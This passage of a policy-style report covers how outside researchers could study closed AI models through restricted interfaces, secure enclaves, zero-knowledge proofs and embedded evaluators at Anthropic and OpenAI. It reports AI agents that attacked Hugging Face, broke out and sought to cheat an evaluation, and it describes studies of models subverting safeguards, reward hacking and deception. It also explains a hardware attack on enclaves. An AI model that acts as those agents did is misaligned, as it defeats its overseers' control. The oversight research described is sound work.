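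- *Input privacy* protects the weights and the evaluator's data during the computation, through encryption, secure hardware or an interface that limits queries.
- *Output privacy* limits what someone can work out from the results, for example by adding noise.
- *Input verification* uses digital signatures or hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, to check that nobody has swapped the model.
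- *Output verification* lets readers check that nobody has altered the reported results.
- *Flow governance* controls who may do what, through assigned roles, isolated networks, bandwidth limits and permanent logs.

Legal safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, support all of these, but Tlaie and Farrell warn that the safeguards must not weaken whistleblower protections.

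Some of their tools suit interpretability better than others. One form of encryption would let an evaluator compute on data without decrypting it, but they say it is far from ready for modern language models. To keep outputs private, they suggest differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide any one person's data. In the lie-detection session, this would mainly hide individual transcripts, which the researcher supplied, whereas the developer wants to hide the model. Added noise also did not stop Hasan and Vassilev's attack once they adjusted their step sizes. Bandwidth limits and query restrictions look more useful here and are much simpler.

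Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, but they thought legal and geopolitical obstacles made these feasible for now only as voluntary arrangements. Voluntary arrangements have since progressed faster than remote access. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt already had employee-level access at Anthropic in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's pilot, which NPR describes as more restrictive, also relies on embedded evaluators. Developers seem to find it easier to trust a few people they know than to build an interface that strangers can use safely.

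### Slow work, spent budgets and doubts about the model

The closest working precedent for a restricted research interface is a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 user conversations with Claude without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and totals. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time.

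Anthropic's own staff normally refine their questions over many rounds, but the outside researchers couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. They tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff checked every category by hand before release. They removed one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected its wording had produced misleading results.

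An interpretability study would probably have the same trouble. The researcher can practise on an open model, but the best layer and settings may differ on the closed one. If staff take two working days to review each result and the researcher tries 20 variations, the reviews alone take eight weeks. Automatically approving small, standard outputs, such as a probe's accuracy, would save most of that time. Staff could then review only the final probe and anything unusual.

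The Anthropic pilot also suggests a way to test such an interface. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one category to a popular open-source tool, and Anthropic now plans to require many more users per category. A developer could similarly put an open-weight model behind its research interface and pay specialists to reconstruct the weights. Anyone could then compare the reconstruction with the public weights to measure how much had leaked.

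**Budgets and replication.** Each model run in the lie-detection study uses 10 million tokens. If the first group tested five layers in separate runs, it would use up a budget of 50 million and leave none for replication. Reading all five layers in one run would use 10 million tokens in total. The server could also save the averaged activations, which would take up only 1.6 gigabytes for five layers, so that a second group could train new probes without running the model again. But the second group could not use the saved activations to find an error in how the first group collected them, so the developer should also reserve enough budget for at least one complete rerun.

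Bucknall and Trager ask for clarity about which model a researcher is using, but a researcher working through a remote interface has to trust what the developer says. The server could run a compressed or newer version by mistake, and restrictions can make this harder to notice. For example, Finlayson and colleagues' method for detecting a changed model relies on logit information, which a cautious developer may withhold.

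A researcher can rerun the same 50 transcripts at the start of every session and compare the probe's scores. A difference would be a warning that something had changed. Matching scores would suggest that the model had stayed the same, but proving that it was the named model to begin with would require evidence from secure hardware or cryptography.

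## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Several techniques can reduce the trust that a restricted interface requires. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that the machine's operator should not be able to read, so a developer and a researcher can combine secret files there without showing them to each other. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Other methods compute directly on encrypted data.

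| Technique | What stays secret | What it proves | Cost in 2026 | Interpretability work it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Weights from the researcher, and tests from the developer | Which software ran, if the hardware is sound | 1–3% at best, about double in bad cases | Any operation whose code both parties approve |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights from the researcher, but not tests from the developer | That an output came from particular weights | Roughly 100 times the cost of running the model | Outputs now, probe scores in principle |
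| Computing on encrypted data | Tests from whoever runs the model | Nothing about which model ran | Too slow for large language models | Very little |

Keeping tests secret from the developer matters mostly to auditors. Most academics can show the developer their prompts, but they need to know which model they are studying.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator can run private prompts on a closed model inside an enclave:

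1. One party starts an enclave on a machine with a suitable processor and GPU. The processor creates a new encryption key, encrypts everything the enclave keeps in main memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of it. It signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed statement is called a remote attestation.
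3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Each also sends a random number that the statement must include, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and test code. They use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
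5. Both parties review the code. The enclave runs it only after both approve.
6. The enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

The parties can also put encrypted files on the machine before attestation and release just the keys afterward. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) use a separate service that checks the attestation and then hands over the keys. The standard check of the processor and GPU took about 1.2 seconds on their machine.

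A matching hash is useful only if the parties know which software it identifies. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend open-source software that always compiles to the same file, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash.

Code review is difficult when the code is secret, and the code that runs a model reveals its architecture. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave. This suits a developer hiding its architecture better than a researcher hiding an experiment. A researcher's code could copy a weight matrix into its results using only addition and multiplication, so the developer would still want to see how that code produces its output.

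### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for submitting, approving and running code on data that the user can't see. In 2024 it ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, a public model with 124 million parameters, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The computation ran in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud.

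The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, or about 4% of that time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with Claude.

The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for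 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

The technical report gives neither test scores nor the model's size. The model ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so at two bytes per weight it probably has fewer than 40 billion weights. Google calls it "frontier class", but it was one of the smaller models in a family that Google has since replaced. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on such a procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure would work for a developer's largest model.

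Trask and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or approve-list all of Google's proprietary code, because replacing all of it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

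Neither pilot included any interpretability. AVERI's staff received the model's answers and judged them, which amounts to black-box access with private prompts.

The main burden, as in 2024, was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Shared standards might reduce that time, and the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on research to inform voluntary standards. Good Ventures lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million to OpenMined for its work on enclaves and frontier models.

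### How much an enclave slows a study down

Published overheads range from almost nothing to about double, depending on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same NVIDIA B200 machine with protection on and off. A well-configured system lost 1–3% of its speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, which is the nearest figure for a fine-tuning study. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they published unfavorable results too.

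Schambach and colleagues report a much higher throughput overhead of 35–63% for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, an older GPU. The overhead shrank as the machine handled more requests at once.

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. With protection on, each command takes about 12 extra microseconds. Commercial software avoids much of this delay by bundling commands together. Interpretability code often can't, because it has to stop between layers to read or change activations. When Asad and Grunseid sent commands one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model, it produced 127 tokens per second with protection and 246 without. A steering study that generates a lot of text could therefore take about twice as long in an enclave.

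A probe study would be slowed much less, because it reads finished transcripts and can process thousands of tokens with each command. Suppose the 320-billion-weight example model needs 1,000 commands to process a batch, and each takes an extra 31 microseconds, the highest figure that Asad and Grunseid give. The total delay would be 31 milliseconds. A batch of 32 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6.4 seconds on eight GPUs at the speed assumed earlier, so the delay would add only 0.5%. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs would add more, up to 14.5% in a test with long inputs.

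Model size is a harder limit. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for the example model's 640 gigabytes of weights. Asad and Grunseid ran an open model with 397 billion parameters this way. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting organised by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes current enclaves as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Those models need several machines, and the 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal information about the model.

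An enclave can run any interpretability operation, including patching, gradients and fine-tuning. It protects the weights while the code runs but does not limit what the approved code returns, so the developer still needs the export limits of a restricted interface.

### When one party owns the machine

Enclaves were designed to protect data from a cloud company's software and administrators, not from someone who opens the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that used a homemade device between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The researchers built the device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

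The attack works because recent server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way every time, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. To sign an attestation, the processor reads a secret one-time number a few bits at a time and looks up the matching entry for those bits in a table. The attacker records how each entry looks when encrypted, then watches which entries the processor reads. If each read reveals four bits, 64 reads reveal a 256-bit number, from which the attacker can calculate the signing key.

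With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false attestation for any software on any machine. They passed NVIDIA's check while running unprotected programs. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.

GPU memory may be another weak point. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls which programs can read the weights in GPU memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted.

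Trask and colleagues claim that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the enclave. After TEE.fail, a company with its own servers and a technician may not need the manufacturer. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, the servers and the attestation service, so AVERI still had to trust Google not to attack its own machines. I think that trust was reasonable, because Google would have risked a scandal to obtain some test prompts. The enclave also protected AVERI against the more likely problem of prompts accidentally ending up in a log and later in training data.

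The risk to a developer is much greater if the university owns the machine, because someone with physical access could then steal the weights using equipment that costs less than a laptop. A developer would be right to refuse to send a frontier model to an enclave in a university department. It could more reasonably use its own data centre, where only the researcher's prompts are at risk from the machine's owner, or a neutral one that neither party can enter. Chuang and colleagues say that some enclave users now check that a processor is in a secure location, or accept only specific processors they know to be in one.

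Ordinary software faults can also defeat an enclave. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in the enclaves where Meta runs AI features on private WhatsApp messages. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protections. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, can enter a protected virtual machine and read its data unless the operator adds further protection. Outsiders also can't easily check the whole system, because NVIDIA's part is proprietary and hard to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A developer should therefore pay for an independent review before putting valuable weights in a new enclave system.

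### Proving that an output came from particular weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights or relying on secret keys inside a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value C calculated from the weights W and a random number r. Nobody can work out the weights from C, and the developer can't find different weights that produce the same C. When a researcher sends a prompt x, the developer returns the answer y and a proof that it knows a W and r that produce C, and that the model with those weights turns x into y.

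The researcher can check the proof with much less work than running the model. For example, the small matrix from the section on leaks, with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3), turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 2) and the input (1, 2) into (4, 5). Suppose a dishonest developer reports (4, 6) for the second input. The researcher adds the first input to twice the second, which gives (3, 5), and multiplies this by the matrix to get (11, 12). The same combination of the reported outputs is (11, 14), so at least one output is wrong. A single multiplication by the matrix could check thousands of outputs. If the researcher chooses the multipliers at random after seeing the outputs, errors are very unlikely to cancel out.

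In this example, the checker knows the matrix. Zero-knowledge systems use related checks that let the developer prove the result against the commitment while keeping the matrix hidden.

Proving is still expensive for the developer, but costs have fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares recent systems by the time they take per parameter and token, in trillionths of a second:

| System | Model | Time per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
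|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger model that uses part of its weights for each token | 0.56 (active parameters only) | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 | No |

Some of the improvement comes from better hardware. Sable's GPU, for example, has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's.

At FlashProve's rate, proving one token from the example model would take about 0.18 seconds. Proving all 10 million tokens in the previous section's lie-detection study would take about 500 chip-hours, compared with 4.5 to run the model. At $3 per chip-hour, the proofs would cost about $1,500, which is over a hundred times the cost of running the model but far less than the staff time for setting up a study. At zkLLM's rate, the same proofs would cost about $80,000.

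This estimate applies a rate from one kind of model to another. Longer transcripts would also take more time to prove, because attention compares every position with every other, so a transcript ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. *NanoZK* (2026) identifies attention as the main obstacle to proving larger models. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of how a model was trained, one step of attention took 56–64% of the proving time on small models with 512-token inputs. *zkLLMPoT* also reports that the commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. For the example model, this would take 11 to 13 hours, but it would only need to be done once.

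Developers can save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses proofs of randomly sampled layers and includes one run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If a researcher checks eight of a model's 80 layers, a developer that swapped the entire model would almost certainly be caught, but one that changed a single layer would escape detection 90% of the time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method that gives up some secrecy. The paper reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the lighter method took milliseconds to commit to a run and open parts of it for checking. However, each check reveals some of the model's activations and weights. That might be acceptable with a government auditor whom the developer trusts, but anyone else who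 ran repeated checks would gradually obtain the model.

Researchers could probably extend these proofs to some interpretability work. A linear probe on the example model adds 16,384 multiplications to a computation with hundreds of billions, so proving its score should take almost no extra work. Steering along one direction also adds little. Patching and gradients would need longer proofs because they involve several runs or a backward pass. In every case the developer sees the researcher's prompts, and the proof guarantees only that the calculation is right, not, for example, that a probe detects lying.

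### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. In secure multi-party computation, several computers work out the answer together, each holding a piece of the data that looks meaningless on its own. Either method could in theory hide a researcher's prompts from the developer without an enclave. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rule out both for large language models because the computation required is "prohibitive". This agrees with Tlaie and Farrell's earlier assessment.

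Their alternative, Talaria, combines an enclave with a disguise that takes less computation. The enclave holds the prompt and adds a random mask to each vector before sending it to the developer's GPUs. For example, with the same small matrix, a vector of (1, 1) and a mask of (5, 2), the GPU receives (6, 3) and returns (15, 3). The enclave already has the result for the mask alone, (12, 1), and subtracts it to get the correct answer, (3, 2). Against Talaria, attackers who could previously reconstruct more than 97.5% of the tokens recovered 1.34% on average.

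Talaria suits private chat better than interpretability. The enclave receives matching inputs and outputs for the model's matrices, and anyone with enough of these pairs could work out the matrices. Huang and colleagues prevent this by restricting what software the enclave may run. If researchers could export activations from the enclave, the safety of the weights would again depend on the export rules and the hardware.

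### Is the studied model the deployed one?

A developer could give a researcher one model and its customers another, either deliberately or because it has updated the product. The researcher needs evidence that the study used particular weights and separate evidence that the product uses the same ones, because the first does not establish the second.

If a developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights or a hash of them, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a study's results came from those weights. Customers' answers then need the same kind of evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as achievable with current methods and useful to developers too, since it would expose tampering by an insider. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign each output to tie it to a specific set of weights.

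Generating a proof for every customer's answer would be far too expensive, but a developer could do so for a random sample. If a proof takes 110 times as much computation as inference, proving one answer in 10,000 adds about 1% to the total computation. With 300 random checks, there would be about a 95% chance of catching a developer that used a different model for 1% of requests. This works only if the developer commits to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove.

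A model's hash changes completely if even one weight changes. Developers often compress a model before deployment, so the product's hash may not match the studied model's even when no one has cheated. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an enclave system that can attest that one model is a compressed or fine-tuned version of another without revealing either. The system added less than 11% overhead to common operations, but it doesn't cover physical attacks, so whoever owns the machine could still forge the evidence.

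To support an auditor's claims about a product, the attestation or proof must cover the product's hidden instructions, filters and sampling settings as well as the model's weights. According to *Sable*, zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions, whereas Sable fixes every rounding step. A proof that uses approximations might therefore cover a slightly different calculation from the one customers get.

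Recomputation is a simpler method, in which a trusted party reruns logged prompts and compares the answers. It avoids most of the cryptography, but the trusted party must have the weights. Small differences in the order of arithmetic on GPUs can also change the answers, though *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a prototype that deals with this.

An academic studying models in general may not need any evidence about the product. The developer would only need to publish a hash of the model at the start of the study and attest to the same hash when another group repeats it, which takes little effort.

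### Closed weights on other people's hardware

Some developers already let closed models run outside their premises. OpenAI has a model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Google offers Gemini on customers' servers. These arrangements suggest that developers will accept outside hardware when they trust the customer and the protections.

Los Alamos and commercial customers are weaker precedents for a university. Los Alamos is a US nuclear weapons laboratory with physical security that no computer science department has. Commercial customers pay, and they want the model's answers, not its activations. A university would do better to propose a host like Los Alamos than its own server room. The host would guard the machine, the developer would check the attestation before releasing the weights, and the researchers would submit code and receive only the results that everyone had approved.

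## Researchers working on the developer's premises

If researchers work at the developer's offices, on its own computers, the developer doesn't have to send its model anywhere, even in encrypted form. Security staff check what the researchers take home. The simplest version is a secure reading room, where visitors study selected material under supervision. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting such assessments in 2026, and one of OpenAI's current pilots includes analysis of model internals.

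### From a reading room to a desk in the office

Other industries have long used reading rooms, and Charnock and colleagues describe several. In US patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices and can't take a copy away. Companies planning a merger put sensitive data in a "clean room" that logs every visit. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.

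An AI developer could put a workstation in a reading room and connect it to the servers that run the model. A researcher could then look at activations token by token, try another layer when the first looked odd, and write new code on the spot. The developer only has to check what leaves the room, whereas with a restricted interface it has to check everything that reaches the researcher's screen.

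A locked room protects the weights well because there are so many of them. Suppose a visitor smuggled in a camera and photographed 2,000 weights at a time. Copying all 320 billion weights of the example model from earlier sections would take 160 million photographs, or about five years at one per second. The room protects short secrets much less well, because a visitor could remember something like the model's number of layers.

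Any remote arrangement carries the risk of stolen logins, which Charnock and colleagues note are among the most common ways into an organisation's systems. Attackers also target evaluators such as METR, which disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, and in a later one, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can avoid much of this risk by requiring visitors to use company laptops on its own network.

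An embedded assessment gives evaluators access to the developer's staff and working systems, in addition to what a reading room offers. Charnock and colleagues say this access should be comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could work remotely, as remote employees do, but Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site work because it allows stronger controls and easier conversations.

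They list five benefits. Three mainly concern auditing a company: examining how it uses AI internally, finding weaknesses before they cause incidents, and investigating incidents faster. The other two, safer access to sensitive systems and more freedom to follow up surprises, matter as much for interpretability as for auditing. During an assessment at OpenAI, for example, evaluators could ask how staff had constructed the datasets and request a fuller set of transcripts. An interpretability researcher might need to ask whether a saved activation was recorded before or after a normalisation step, because a wrong guess could waste a week.

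The challenges that Charnock and colleagues discuss are among the reasons for refusal covered earlier. On-site work makes one of them worse, because visitors may overhear confidential information. Having researchers work in a reading room away from the developer's research teams avoids most of that problem but gives them fewer chances to ask for help.

### Seven choices to make before a visit

Charnock and colleagues organise the design of an embedded assessment around seven questions. They answer them for evaluators, and an interpretability project would need different answers to several of them.

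| Question | Charnock and colleagues' answer for assessments | What an interpretability study would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| What can visitors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment | Fixed versions of a model, with named operations on their internals |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | Mostly from the model, with help from an engineer who knows how it runs |
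| How long do they stay? | Continuously | A few months, perhaps split into two visits |
| When do they come? | At all times, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Between releases, when engineers have time |
| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance | Terms agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | A paper that lets others test the method |
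| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | The same people, if the study finds something dangerous |

Academics and evaluators differ most in how long they stay. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment because developers' internal systems change so quickly that findings about them soon go out of date. A finding about how a model represents false statements lasts longer, at least while the model remains available, so an academic can ask for a much smaller commitment than an evaluator.

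### What the first evaluators could see

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, direct access to the chain of thought, but it doesn't mention activations.

In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and could read the models' raw chains of thought.

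Charnock and colleagues describe METR's three-week visit to Anthropic that March as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A member of Anthropic's staff initiated it, separately from the risk report. A university group may therefore do better by finding one interested employee than by writing to the company.

The next embedded assessment took place at OpenAI that summer, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned two days on site and stayed for six. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. A person reading one entry every ten seconds for eight hours a day would have covered about 1.4% of the entries in six days. The investigators therefore gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

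Being in OpenAI's building gave the investigators more documents and conversations, but they could not query or experiment on the model involved, or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

That restriction would have ruled out an interpretability study. Anyone with the same version of the model can closely reproduce the agents' activations by running it on a saved transcript. An investigator with the model and the transcripts could check, for example, whether a probe for test awareness responded just before the agents decided to break out. With only the transcripts, the investigator would have to rely on what the agents wrote.

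### The September pledges

The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for examining models before they are finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

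In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, under an ongoing arrangement. Altman then promised, on 12 September, that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers Altman's personal pledge much stronger than OpenAI's commitment under the Accord.

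By the end of the month, the evaluators were already worried about how the companies would carry out these promises. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may have little value if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to verify or disprove. This is a sensible design for an audit, but it is poorly suited to research on questions the claims don't cover.

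### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team on 15 October. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Their tools are roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

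METR's access changed a lot between its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under earlier terms and had only Anthropic's internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have found it harder to make that case from Anthropic's account alone.

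On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Both November publications are about AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's research, so they are not a precedent for studying activations. Employee-like access for a risk team may not include the tools Anthropic's interpretability team uses.

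Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published priorities and principles for outside assessors in September and announced its four pilots on 16 November. It said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. The table compares the four pilots with the summer investigation and METR's work at Anthropic. "Not mentioned" means that the public descriptions of the access don't list an item, though assessors may still be able to see it.

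| Assessor and host | People and time | Checkpoints | Training data | Chains of thought | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer | Six days on site | None they could query | Not mentioned | Agents' transcripts | None, since they could not run the model |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
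| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected checkpoints | Relevant data | Not mentioned, but one question concerns the model's reasoning | Not mentioned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | Transcripts from training runs | Raw | Not mentioned |
| METR at OpenAI, alignment pilot | Not mentioned | Relevant checkpoints from one training run | Records of the model's attempts at tasks in that run | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
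| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Model internals" |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also gets tools and computing power for its own tests.

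Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. The review starts in early December and lasts six weeks. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the available models and can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

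METR has more freedom. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed resources, and can change its experiments as it learns more. These are the published terms closest to open-ended research. An interpretability group could propose the same structure, with a fixed model and set of operations but no fixed hypothesis.

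### Goodfire and the model's internals

Goodfire's pilot is the only one of the four whose public description includes white-box work. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use its software on OpenAI's model internals. Their main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

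Two of Goodfire's other projects suggest what this might involve. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time. A developer could run such probes throughout training and stop when the signal became more common. Goodfire had an obvious reason to offer this to OpenAI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

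The other project used a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Goodfire predicted, before a full training run, how the model's behaviour would change, traced a decline in safety to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes. To do the same at OpenAI, Goodfire would probably need several checkpoints, the training examples and permission to run small training experiments, as well as activations, which is much more access than it would need to test a single probe on a finished model.

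The Ai2 project is also easier for outsiders to check, because they can take the same open model and data and look for the same faulty examples. At OpenAI, only the company's staff or another approved visitor could do so. Goodfire's most useful publications from the pilot would probably describe methods that other people can try on open models, with the results from OpenAI as evidence that those methods also work on frontier models.

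The pilot is a precedent for access to internals but not for independent research, because OpenAI's researchers are both the hosts and the main audience, and The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire. The public description is also incomplete, since "analyse model internals" could mean reading activations at one layer or could include steering, gradients and fine-tuning. A university that wants to cite Goodfire as a precedent should ask OpenAI which of these it approved.

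### Is this employee-like access?

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but wrote that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's commitment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

NPR reported more detailed objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx is concerned because outsiders need employees to tell them what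 they have missed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

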